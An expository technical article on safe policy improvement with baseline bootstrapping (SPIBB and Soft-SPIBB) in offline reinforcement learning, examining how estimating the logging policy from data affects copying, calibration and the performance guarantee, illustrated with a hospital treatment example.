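# Safe policy improvement when the logging policy must be estimated from data

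## What does baseline bootstrapping use the logging policy for?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to make sequences of decisions from rewards. The program gets a fixed set of records of past decisions and cannot try anything out. It must return a new decision rule that, with high probability, does no worse than the rule that produced the records. Hospital files are a typical example. They list each patient's state (blood pressure, lab values, time since admission), the treatment the doctor chose and what happened next, but not the rule the doctors used to choose.

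That gap matters because a well-known method for the problem, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the old rule wherever there are few records, so the program needs that rule in some form.

### The setting

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$ that never exceeds $R_{max}$ in size, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. If 45% of patients in the same condition get the same drug, the doctors' policy has a 0.45 there. The value of a policy in a state is the discounted sum of rewards it earns on average from that state on:

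$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. The performance $\rho(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the initial state of the true environment, whose transition probabilities and rewards are unknown.

The logging policy, $\pi_b$, is the true rule that chose the actions in the dataset. Most papers call it the behavior policy or the baseline. "Baseline" here means the policy that an algorithm copies and tries to beat, which in the original theory is the logging policy itself. The dataset is a list of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) grouped into trajectories, and one patient's stay is one trajectory. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that $s'$ came next. The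 estimated MDP uses the averages in the data as if they were the truth:

$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}, \qquad \hat R(s,a) = \text{mean reward recorded for } (s,a)$$

A trained policy $\pi$ counts as a safe improvement if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure and $\zeta$ is a slack, which allows a policy slightly worse than the doctors' to pass. The criterion also judges a policy only relative to the doctors' policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB assumes the baseline is itself safe. If the old practice harms patients, the guarantee only ensures that the new policy won't do much worse.

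### Why the program should not simply optimize

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) tested the obvious approach, which is to compute the best policy for the estimated MDP and deploy it. The test used a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions with fresh datasets, the optimized policies beat the baseline on average, but fairly often one was catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets.

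A logging policy takes some actions only rarely, so even a large dataset can contain state-action pairs with one or two observations. If an action was tried twice and happened to succeed both times, the estimated MDP gives it a success probability of 1, and a policy optimized on that MDP will favor it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) adds that even on very small tasks, the least-observed pair almost always has a count of zero.

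More data would cure this in principle. Laroche and colleagues give a count that suffices for unconstrained optimization to be safe, provided every single pair reaches it:

$$\frac{8V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

where $V_{max}$ is the largest possible return. For a grid of 25 states and four actions, with $\gamma = 0.95$, returns of at most 1, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about eight million observations per pair. No hospital has that.

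### The copying rule

SPIBB drops the requirement that every pair reach a high count. The user picks a count threshold $N_\wedge$, and the algorithm optimizes only over policies that satisfy

$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_b(a|s) \quad \text{whenever } N(s,a) < N_\wedge$$

The algorithm searches by ordinary policy iteration, starting from the baseline. It first computes the action values $Q$ of the current policy in the estimated MDP. Then, in each state, it keeps the rare actions at their baseline probabilities and gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest $Q$. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. A threshold of zero makes the optimization unconstrained, and a threshold above every count returns the baseline.

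Suppose the hospital has seen 20 patients in one state, has four treatments for it, and, for now, knows the doctors' true probabilities of choosing each treatment. The threshold is 7, which Simão and colleagues use in their experiments on finite MDPs. The estimated values are invented for illustration.

| Treatment | Logging probability | Count | Estimated value | Unconstrained optimum | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
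| A | 0.45 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.05 |

The unconstrained optimizer gives everyone treatment C based on data from two patients. SPIBB keeps the doctors' probabilities of 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D, and moves the remaining 0.85 to B, the better of the two treatments with enough data. The data contain nothing about D, so the programmer has to make up a starting value for it in the unconstrained method. When Laroche and colleagues made that value optimistic, the results were awful, so they reported only runs with a pessimistic one.

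The same paper describes a looser variant in which the new policy can give a rare action at most its baseline probability. In the example, it would keep C at 0.10, drop D to zero if D's assumed value is low, and give B the other 0.90. In most of the paper's experiments, this variant performed better than the strict rule and was also safer, but the paper's safety proof does not cover it.

### The softer constraint

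A threshold treats a treatment with six observations like one with none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. Their Soft-SPIBB permits any policy that satisfies, in every state,

$$\sum_{a} e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

The weight $e(s,a)$ bounds the error of the estimated MDP at that pair and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Moving probability between two well-observed actions therefore uses little of the budget, while moving it to or from a rare one uses much more. SPIBB is the special case in which the weight is infinite for rare pairs and $\epsilon/2$ for the rest. The absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2, so the constraint then never binds on the well-observed actions.

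Suppose the weight in the hospital example is $1/\sqrt{N}$ itself and the budget is 0.1. Shifting probability from A to C uses $0.32 + 0.71$, or about 1.02, of the budget per unit moved, and gives the largest gain in estimated value per unit of budget. The budget covers a shift of about 0.10, so the new policy is roughly 0.35, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. Soft-SPIBB does act on the two encouraging cases of treatment C, but only a little, and D's probability doesn't change because its weight is infinite.

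The original safety proof for the general Soft-SPIBB algorithm assumes that the expected error at the next state-action pair is never more than a fixed multiple, smaller than $1/\gamma$, of the error at the current pair. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample to this assumption in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. Each end state gets about $1/n$ of the visits, so its error is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the first state's. At $\gamma = 0.95$, two end states are enough to break the assumption. They prove safety for a modified version that also requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state of the estimated MDP. The version without this requirement is still widely used because it performs well in experiments.

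### One policy, three roles

Both rules contain $\pi_b$, which has three roles. It generated the data, it is the fallback where data are scarce, and it is the baseline for measuring improvement. These roles do not all require the same knowledge of $\pi_b$, so the whole method does not necessarily fail when $\pi_b$ is unknown.

Computing the counts and the estimated MDP requires only the records, not the doctors' action probabilities. The safety proof, however, requires that $\pi_b$ produced the records. It divides each trajectory into longer steps, each consisting of a well-observed action followed by any rare actions the baseline takes until the next well-observed choice. Laroche and colleagues note in a footnote to the proof that the logged trajectories are valid samples of these longer steps only if they come from $\pi_b$.

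In practice, SPIBB seems to tolerate violations of this condition fairly well. Laroche and colleagues reran their grid experiment with data from a policy that moved at random, but kept the original baseline for the copying and the comparison. SPIBB still clearly beat its competitors, and it failed to be completely safe only with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer. They think the condition mainly ensures that the dataset covers the paths the baseline tends to take. The result comes from one small environment, so it is suggestive at best, but it does show that the policy that generated the data can differ from the one SPIBB falls back on.

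To fall back on the logging policy, SPIBB needs some of its actual probabilities. In the example, these are 0.10 and 0.05. It doesn't need the split between 0.45 and 0.40, because it uses only their total, 0.85, which is what remains after subtracting the other two. Unfortunately, the probabilities it needs belong to the treatments with two observations and none, which are the hardest to recover from the files. Soft-SPIBB needs all four probabilities.

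If the doctors stay on the ward, a program can fall back on them without knowing any probabilities. In states without a well-supported improvement, the algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) defers to the clinician, who decides as before. SPIBB's own rule could also run this way at the bedside. The program would ask the doctor for a choice, carry it out if it is C or D, and use B if it is A or B. Over many patients, this reproduces the probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 exactly. Training would still require these probabilities, because the value of the new policy in a state is an average over its actions, including the copied ones. Falling back on a person also doesn't work for an automated dialogue system meant to replace its human operators, because there is nobody to ask once it is running.

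Baseline bootstrapping uses the logging policy as the standard for judging a new policy. The criterion compares $\rho(\pi)$ with $\rho(\pi_b)$, which is how well the doctors did. This can be estimated directly from their patients' outcomes, without a formula for the doctors' behavior. Some older methods for safe improvement assume that this performance is known, rather than the policy. Laroche and colleagues thought it more natural to assume a known policy, since the aim is to improve an existing one.

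Estimating the new policy's performance before deployment is harder and can require the old policy's probabilities. Importance sampling, a common technique, weights each logged trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The slack in SPIBB's guarantee also includes the baseline's value in the estimated MDP, and calculating that value requires an explicit baseline policy. A hospital could instead run a silent trial, an option Sharma and colleagues mention. The program makes recommendations while doctors go on treating patients as usual, so the trial doesn't require a formula for the doctors' policy.

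### Where the policy is missing

Whether it is reasonable to assume a known $\pi_b$ depends on whether a program or a person chose the logged actions. If a program chose them, its owner can usually look up the probabilities. Nadjahi and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that most such datasets come from an earlier system running an earlier algorithm, and they give dialogue, robotics and pharmaceutical treatment as examples. A year later, Simão and colleagues listed dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as areas where people supervise the data collection and the baseline remains unknown. Both papers can be right about dialogue and pharmaceuticals, since a chatbot's logs come with a policy and a human operator's do not. For medicine, the second description seems more accurate, because nobody can expect to know the functional form of a doctor's behavior, as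 Sharma and colleagues note.

In these areas, Laroche and colleagues note, the effect of a treatment or a planting scheme may become measurable only after several years, and a bad policy could stay in force all that time. There is therefore a strong case for a safety guarantee in the same areas where its main input, the logging policy, is likely to be missing.

Much of the literature still assumes that the logging policy is known. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the problem as improving on a given behavior policy. Galesloot and colleagues also take the baseline as known, but add that it can be estimated from the dataset instead. In the hospital example, that means estimating the probabilities 0.10 and 0.05 from 20 patients, of whom two received treatment C and none received D.

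## How is the logging policy estimated from its own data?

The simplest way to estimate the doctors' policy is to count. Let $N(s)$ be the number of times state $s$ occurs in the records. Simão and colleagues define the estimated baseline as

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} & \text{if } N(s) > 0 \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{|A|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The estimated probability of an action in a state is the fraction of the state's records in which that action was taken. If the state has no records, all actions get the same probability. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, so no other policy makes the logged actions more probable. The formula is still used, for example by Galesloot and colleagues to estimate the baselines in their experiments.

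In the hospital example, the threshold is still 7 and the 20 patients give the following estimate.

| Treatment | True probability | Count | Estimated probability | SPIBB, true baseline | SPIBB, estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

SPIBB now moves 0.90 of the probability to treatment B and never gives D. The estimate for C is exact only by luck. Doctors who choose C with probability 0.10 give it to exactly two of 20 patients about 29% of the time, and to none 12% of the time.

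D is missing more often. If the 20 choices are independent, the chance of never seeing it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. It appears once in 38% of datasets, which gives the correct estimate of 0.05, and at least twice in 26%, which gives 0.10 or more. The estimate averages 0.05 over datasets, so counting does not systematically underestimate the probability of rare actions. But a hospital has only one dataset, and D may be missing from it.

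The estimated zero does conveniently remove D's made-up value from the calculation. Otherwise, the program would need that value to evaluate any policy that visits this state.

### When losing a treatment does harm

For a single decision, moving D's probability to B changes the expected value by only $0.05\,(Q_B - Q_D)$. If B is truly worth 0.7, patients gain 0.025 when D is truly worth 0.2 and lose 0.01 when D is truly worth 0.9.

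The loss can become large if a patient stays in the same state for many decisions. Over 20 decisions, the doctors would try D at least once with probability 64%, while the SPIBB policy never would. If D is the only treatment that works for this condition, the new policy leaves these patients without an effective treatment. The loss also grows if the new policy sends many more patients into this state than the doctors did.

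*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately drops rare treatments. It estimates the clinicians' policy with decision trees, keeps only the $k$ most common treatments in each state and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. In data on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, with eight treatment options and a reward that rises as disease activity falls, each further cut seemed to help. Current practice averaged −1.1, while the estimated value was −0.5 with the three most common treatments, 0.0 with two and 0.7 with only the most common one. For sepsis, with 25 combinations of drug doses and a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to 100 (every patient survives), policies with the same three cutoffs scored between 74 and 75, against 71.6 for current practice.

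These estimates come from old records rather than trials, and they assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors reserve a rare drug for patients who are sicker in ways the records don't show, the drug will look worse than it is. But the arthritis result makes it plausible that many rare choices are worse than average, and if so, dropping them does no harm or even helps.

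Simão and colleagues give another reason why errors in the estimated logging policy might help. If the estimate gives too much probability to the best action in a state, the trained policy benefits, but if it favors the worst action, the optimizer can direct the policy to other states. The gains and losses from these errors therefore don't cancel out. The argument requires that an alternative path exists and that the estimated MDP is accurate enough to show that the state is bad, which is doubtful where records are fewest.

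### Copying where the estimate is worst

SPIBB copies the estimated baseline where state-action counts are low, and the baseline is estimated from those same counts, so SPIBB relies most on the estimate where there is the least data to support it.

For an action with true probability $p$ in a state with $n$ visits, the typical error of the count estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Relative to $p$ itself, this is

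$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

which for a rare action is about one over the square root of the expected count $np$. In the example this comes to 25% for A, 67% for C and 97% for D. An action right at the threshold, with an expected count of 7, has a relative error of roughly 38%. SPIBB copies C and D, the two with the largest relative errors. Soft-SPIBB has the same problem in a smoother form, since its weights hold the new policy closest to the estimate where the relative error is greatest.

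The absolute errors are smaller for rare actions (0.05 for D against 0.11 for A), and the new policy's performance depends on the absolute error. The count estimate also limits the damage in well-visited states, because a copied probability is always below $N_\wedge/N(s)$. With a threshold of 7, a copied probability is at most 0.30 after 20 visits and below 0.01 after 700.

The problem is most serious in states with few visits. If a state has fewer than seven visits, SPIBB copies the entire estimated policy there. With a single visit, the estimate gives probability 1 to the treatment that doctor chose, and the new policy will give it to every future patient in that state. The estimate is correct on average over many hypothetical datasets, since the copied treatment would be C only 10% of the time. But safe policy improvement must hold for nearly every dataset, so an estimate that is correct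 on average can still violate the guarantee.

### Smoothing and priors

A standard remedy for estimated zeros is to add $\alpha$ imaginary observations to every action:

$$\hat\pi_\alpha(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a) + \alpha}{N(s) + \alpha|A|}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the estimated probabilities in the example become 0.458, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.042. SPIBB then copies the last two and gives B the remaining 0.833, which is closer to the 0.85 it would give with the true policy.

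The result looks good partly because there are only four treatments. The sepsis data has 25 dose combinations. If 20 patients received only four of them, the same formula would assign 47% of the probability to combinations that no doctor chose. A smaller $\alpha$ avoids this but also brings D back toward zero.

In Bayesian terms, the formula is the average over all possible policies after seeing the data, starting from a symmetric Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities). Galesloot and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior for the transition probabilities of their model, and take the most probable value instead of the average, but they leave the policy estimate unsmoothed. A more informative prior would pull toward the hospital's overall habits. If $\bar p(a)$ is the share of all patients who get treatment $a$, and the prior counts as much as $m$ patients, the estimate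 is

$$\frac{N(s,a) + m\,\bar p(a)}{N(s) + m}$$

If 4% of all patients receive D and $m$ is 20, D gets a probability of 0.02 in this state. Simão and colleagues expect priors to work with SPIBB as long as the estimated policy could have produced the dataset, but they don't derive a bound for this case.

Smoothing can also add a harmful treatment to the policy, which plain counting would not do. A count of zero in 20 visits is compatible with any true probability from zero to about 0.14, so the records can't show whether doctors use D rarely or never. If they never use it because it is dangerous for these patients, the smoothed estimate makes SPIBB give D to 4% of them, and the copying rule prevents the optimizer from removing it. The looser variant of SPIBB could still drop D if the programmer assumes a low value for it.

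### States that never repeat

Counting requires that states recur. Two patients rarely have exactly the same blood pressure, lab values and time since admission, so with continuous measurements almost every state has a count of one or zero. Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts, in which nearby states count as fractions of an observation. Simão and colleagues add a radius $d_0$ that sets how near is near enough, and estimate the policy from the result:

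$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{j:\,a_j = a} \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s_j\rVert_2}{d_0}\right\}, \qquad \hat\pi_c(a|s) = \frac{\tilde N(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\tilde N(s,a')}$$

The sum runs over all records with action $a$, and $\lVert s - s_j\rVert_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two states. With $d_0 = 1$, two patients who received C and whose states are 0.2 and 0.5 away from $s$ contribute $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$ observations, and a patient at distance 1 or more contributes nothing. If no record lies within the radius, the estimate is uniform, as before.

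The estimate depends heavily on the radius $d_0$. If it is tiny, most new patients have no neighbors, so their estimated policy is uniform. If it is huge, all patients count almost equally, and the estimate for each new patient is close to the hospital's overall treatment frequencies. A radius in between blends the treatment of different kinds of patients. In the helicopter simulation that Simão and colleagues used, the pseudo-count policy varied little from dataset to dataset but was consistently worse than the logging policy, as one would expect if it blended too much.

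The alternative is a neural network that takes the state as input and produces one probability per action. Training is ordinary behavior cloning: it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the logged actions,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log \hat\pi_\theta(a_j|s_j)$$

A logged action adds 2.3 to the loss if the network gives it probability 0.10, and 4.6 if the network gives it probability 0.01. If the network had a separate probability for every action in every state, minimizing the loss would give the count estimate again, which is 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0 in the example. But the network shares parameters across similar states, so it can learn from patients in other states that doctors sometimes use D.

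A flexible network can also memorize the data. If each state occurs once, the network can bring the loss close to zero by giving every logged action a probability near 1. Simão and colleagues therefore train on 80% of the data, compute the loss on the other 20% after every pass, and keep the version with the smallest validation loss. This check works less well for rare actions than for common ones. If four of the 20 patients in the example go into the validation set, the chance that any of them would have received D is 19%. Across the whole dataset, the common treatments dominate the average loss.

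### Calibration

SPIBB needs the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, not just its predicted treatment. In the example, a classifier that always predicts A is right 45% of the time, the highest accuracy possible, whether it gives A a probability of 0.46 or 0.99. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among all cases where it gives a treatment a probability of 10%, doctors choose that treatment about 10% of the time.

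Most work on estimating the logging policy comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from old records. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the calibration of estimated policies for sepsis treatment in intensive care. The true treatment probabilities are unknown there, so for each test patient they used the treatments given to the 150 physiologically most similar patients in held-out data as the reference. Their similarity measure gave double weight to informative measurements such as lactate and age. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and reference probabilities, so 0.4 means that 40% of the predicted probability would have to move to other treatments to match the reference.

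| Model | Severity 0–4 | Severity 5–9 | Severity 10–13 | Severity 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate nearest neighbors | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

All four models do worst among the sicker patients, for whom there are fewer records, and the neural network's error doubles. Raghu and colleagues also show cases in which the network's predictions are confident but wrong. SPIBB would copy the classifier most in this group because the records are sparse.

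The advantage of nearest neighbors in the table is less certain, because the reference is also a nearest-neighbor estimate and probably favors a model of the same kind. Raghu and colleagues partly addressed this concern with a separate test, in which they divided the patients into two groups and used each model to predict one group's average outcome from the other group's records. With importance sampling, the mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbors and 4.04 for the network when the division was random, and 2.04 and 4.65 when it depended on treatment. The difference disappeared with an estimator that also used a model of the action values.

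Importance sampling is much more sensitive to a bad estimate than SPIBB is, because it divides by the estimated probabilities at every step. Underestimating each one by 5% over 15 decisions inflates a trajectory's weight by a factor of 2.2. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) includes an example in which the resulting bias grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In a simulated navigation task, Raghu and colleagues found that an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could cause an error of more than 50% in the estimated value. This figure doesn't apply to SPIBB, which never divides by $\hat\pi_b$, but the calibration errors in the table do, because SPIBB copies the estimated probabilities directly.

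The best estimate for evaluation can differ from the best estimate for copying. In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found that a policy estimated from the same data often gives more accurate evaluations than the true policy. In the example, the doctors would give A to nine patients on average but gave it to ten. Dividing by the true probability of 0.45 therefore counts A's outcomes 11% too heavily, while dividing by the estimated 0.50 corrects for the surplus. When the goal is to copy the doctors, the surplus only makes the estimate less accurate.

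More recent studies of behavior models routinely report calibration, with mixed results. Matsson and colleagues set aside 20% of their training data for validation and calibration. For arthritis, a combination of trees that separately models the first prescription, the decision to switch and the choice of a new drug had a calibration error of 1.3, compared with 2.7 for a single tree. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reconstructs how an automated health coach chose its tools and style. Even with calibrated classifiers, the expected gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools, and the latter is larger than the entire probability of treatment C. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the importance weights instead of the classifier.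 This reduces evaluation error but doesn't help SPIBB, which doesn't use importance weights.

A low average calibration error doesn't guarantee good probabilities for rare actions, because common treatments can dominate the average. A model that gives every patient the hospital's overall treatment frequencies ignores the patient's condition but is still perfectly calibrated in aggregate. Comparing predictions with the treatments similar patients received, as Raghu and colleagues did, would expose such a model.

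### Which errors more data removes

Sampling error arises because each state has a limited number of recorded choices, and it shrinks with the square root of that number. After 59 visits there is a 95% chance of having seen D at least once, and after about 140 its expected count reaches 7, the threshold at which SPIBB would start to optimize it instead of copying it. Because SPIBB only copies the probabilities of actions seen fewer than 7 times, those estimates never become precise relative to their size. With more visits, either the estimated probability gets smaller or the action reaches the threshold and is no longer copied.

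Smoothing bias comes from pulling the estimate toward something other than the doctors' choices in that state. With $\alpha = 1$ and four treatments, the uniform distribution makes up 17% of the estimate at 20 visits and 2% at 200, so this bias disappears as visits accumulate. The pseudo-count estimate stays biased as long as $d_0$ is fixed, because more patients within the same radius only give a more precise average over the wrong group. The programmer has to reduce the radius as the dataset grows. More data also doesn't remove the bias of a neural network that is too simple for the doctors' behavior, or of any model of records that no single policy describes.

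In unvisited states, the estimate is a uniform default that doesn't reflect how the doctors treat patients. SPIBB copies it in full, so a patient who arrives in such a state gets D with probability 0.25 instead of 0.05. More records from the same hospital gradually cover the states that its patients sometimes reach, but a condition that one patient in 100 develops is still absent from 37% of datasets of 100 patients. States that the doctors' choices never lead to stay empty however long the hospital collects data. With plain counts this rarely matters, because in every visited state the new policy uses only treatments that some doctor used there, and these lead only to states that the doctors' patients could also reach. With smoothing, the new policy also uses treatments that no doctor chose, and these can take a patient into states where the estimate is only the uniform default.

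## How does estimation error enter the improvement bound?

With an estimated baseline, SPIBB copies $\hat\pi_b$ where records are scarce and improves on it elsewhere. But the hospital wants a policy at least as good as its doctors, who follow the true policy $\pi_b$. If $\hat\pi_b$ is a poor estimate, a new policy can improve on it and still do worse than the doctors. Simão and colleagues bound this extra loss in Theorem 3.2 by adding one term to the slack.

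The theorem starts from any algorithm that, given the true baseline, returns a policy within $\zeta$ of the baseline's performance with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the same algorithm gets the count estimate instead, its trained policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \hat\zeta\big) \ge 1 - \hat\delta$$

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log\frac{1}{\delta'}}{2N}}, \qquad \hat\delta = \delta + 2\delta'$$

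$R_{max}$ and $\gamma$ are the reward limit and discount factor from before, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $N$ is the number of trajectories, or patient stays in the hospital example, and the logarithm is natural. The user chooses $\delta'$ to allow for the chance that the records misrepresent how the doctors usually act. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are both 0.05, the guarantee holds with probability 85% instead of 95%. The quantity added to $\zeta$ is the baseline-estimation term.

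The theorem covers both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, but for Soft-SPIBB it relies on the assumption for which Scholl and colleagues found a counterexample. The theorem applies only to finite MDPs and the plain count estimate, not to pseudo-counts or neural networks.

### From performance to occupancy

The proof splits the difference between the new policy and the doctors into two parts:

$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) = \underbrace{\rho(\pi) - \rho(\hat\pi_b)}_{\text{improvement over the estimate}} + \underbrace{\rho(\hat\pi_b) - \rho(\pi_b)}_{\text{error of the estimate}}$$

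To bound the improvement over the estimate, Simão and colleagues reuse the algorithm's original guarantee, with $\hat\pi_b$ as the baseline. That guarantee requires the baseline to have generated the records, but the doctors generated them. Simão and colleagues argue that $\hat\pi_b$ can be treated as a possible logging policy because, as the maximum-likelihood estimate, it was more likely to produce these records than the doctors' policy was. This part of the bound contributes the original guarantee's $\zeta$ and $\delta$.

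The error of the estimate requires a new bound. The proof rewrites performance in terms of occupancy, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad \rho(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Two policies with similar occupancies must have similar performance, because the environment pays both of them the same reward for the same pair. No reward exceeds $R_{max}$ in size, so

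$$|\rho(\hat\pi_b) - \rho(\pi_b)| \le R_{max}\,\big\lVert d^{\hat\pi_b} - d^{\pi_b}\big\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs. This is an application of Hölder's inequality.

Suppose patients in the running example stay in the same state indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the occupancies of the four treatments then sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$.

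| Treatment | Occupancy, doctors | Occupancy, estimate | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The differences sum to 2, so imitating the doctors with this estimate lowers the expected return by at most $2R_{max}$. The expected return can range from $-20R_{max}$ to $20R_{max}$. The loss is this large only if D always yields a reward of $R_{max}$ and A always yields $-R_{max}$.

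### Comparing both policies with the records

Nobody can compute the occupancies of $\pi_b$ and $\hat\pi_b$ directly, because the environment's transition probabilities are unknown. But the records have an occupancy too. Let $d_D(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times the pair appears in a trajectory, averaged over the $N$ trajectories. The distance between the two policies is at most the sum of their distances from the records:

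$$\big\lVert d^{\hat\pi_b} - d^{\pi_b}\big\rVert_1 \le \big\lVert d^{\pi_b} - d_D\big\rVert_1 + \big\lVert d^{\hat\pi_b} - d_D\big\rVert_1$$

A concentration lemma bounds the distance between the doctors' policy and the records. If the trajectories are independent samples, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$

$$\mathbb{P}\Big((1-\gamma)\big\lVert d^{\pi_b} - d_D\big\rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \big(2^{|S||A|} - 2\big)\exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

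The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the occupancies so that they sum to 1, like probabilities.

To prove the lemma, pick any set $E$ of state-action pairs, for example all pairs in which a patient with low blood pressure receives treatment A. For each trajectory, compute the discounted share of time spent in $E$, which is a number between 0 and 1. Replacing one patient's trajectory with another's changes the sum of these shares by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to functions of independent inputs that change only by a limited amount when a single input changes. It implies that the sum exceeds its expected value by $N\varepsilon/2$ or more with probability at most

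$$\exp\left(-\frac{2(N\varepsilon/2)^2}{N}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

This covers one set of pairs. The summed absolute difference between two distributions is twice the largest excess of one over the other on any set. So if the records are at least $\varepsilon$ away from the doctors' occupancy, they exceed it on some set by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Of the $2^{|S||A|}$ sets of pairs, the empty set and the full set can never show an excess, which leaves $2^{|S||A|}-2$. Adding up the failure probabilities for these sets gives the lemma.

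Setting the right-hand side to $\delta'$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{4\log 2\cdot|S||A| + 4\log\frac{1}{\delta'}}{2N}}$$

Since $4\log 2$ is about 2.77, rounding it up to 3 produces the expression in the theorem.

The remaining distance, between the estimated policy and the records, is harder to bound because the program computed $\hat\pi_b$ from those records. Simão and colleagues argue that this dependence helps, because a policy fitted to a dataset should lie closer to it than to a fresh dataset of the same size. They therefore use the same bound again, which doubles the term and adds another $\delta'$ to the failure probability. They support this step, like the treatment of $\hat\pi_b$ as a possible logging policy, with a verbal argument rather than a calculation.

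### What can make the term smaller

If the baseline is known, the user can remove the error entirely by setting SPIBB's threshold above every count or Soft-SPIBB's budget to zero. Both algorithms then return the doctors' policy unchanged, so performance cannot fall below the baseline.

With an estimated baseline, the most cautious setting returns $\hat\pi_b$ instead of the doctors' actual policy, so the difference between the two remains. Neither $N_\wedge$ nor $\epsilon$ appears in the baseline-estimation term. The user can choose $\delta'$, but it has little effect because it sits inside a logarithm next to a much larger number. For a given problem, only more trajectories reduce the term substantially.

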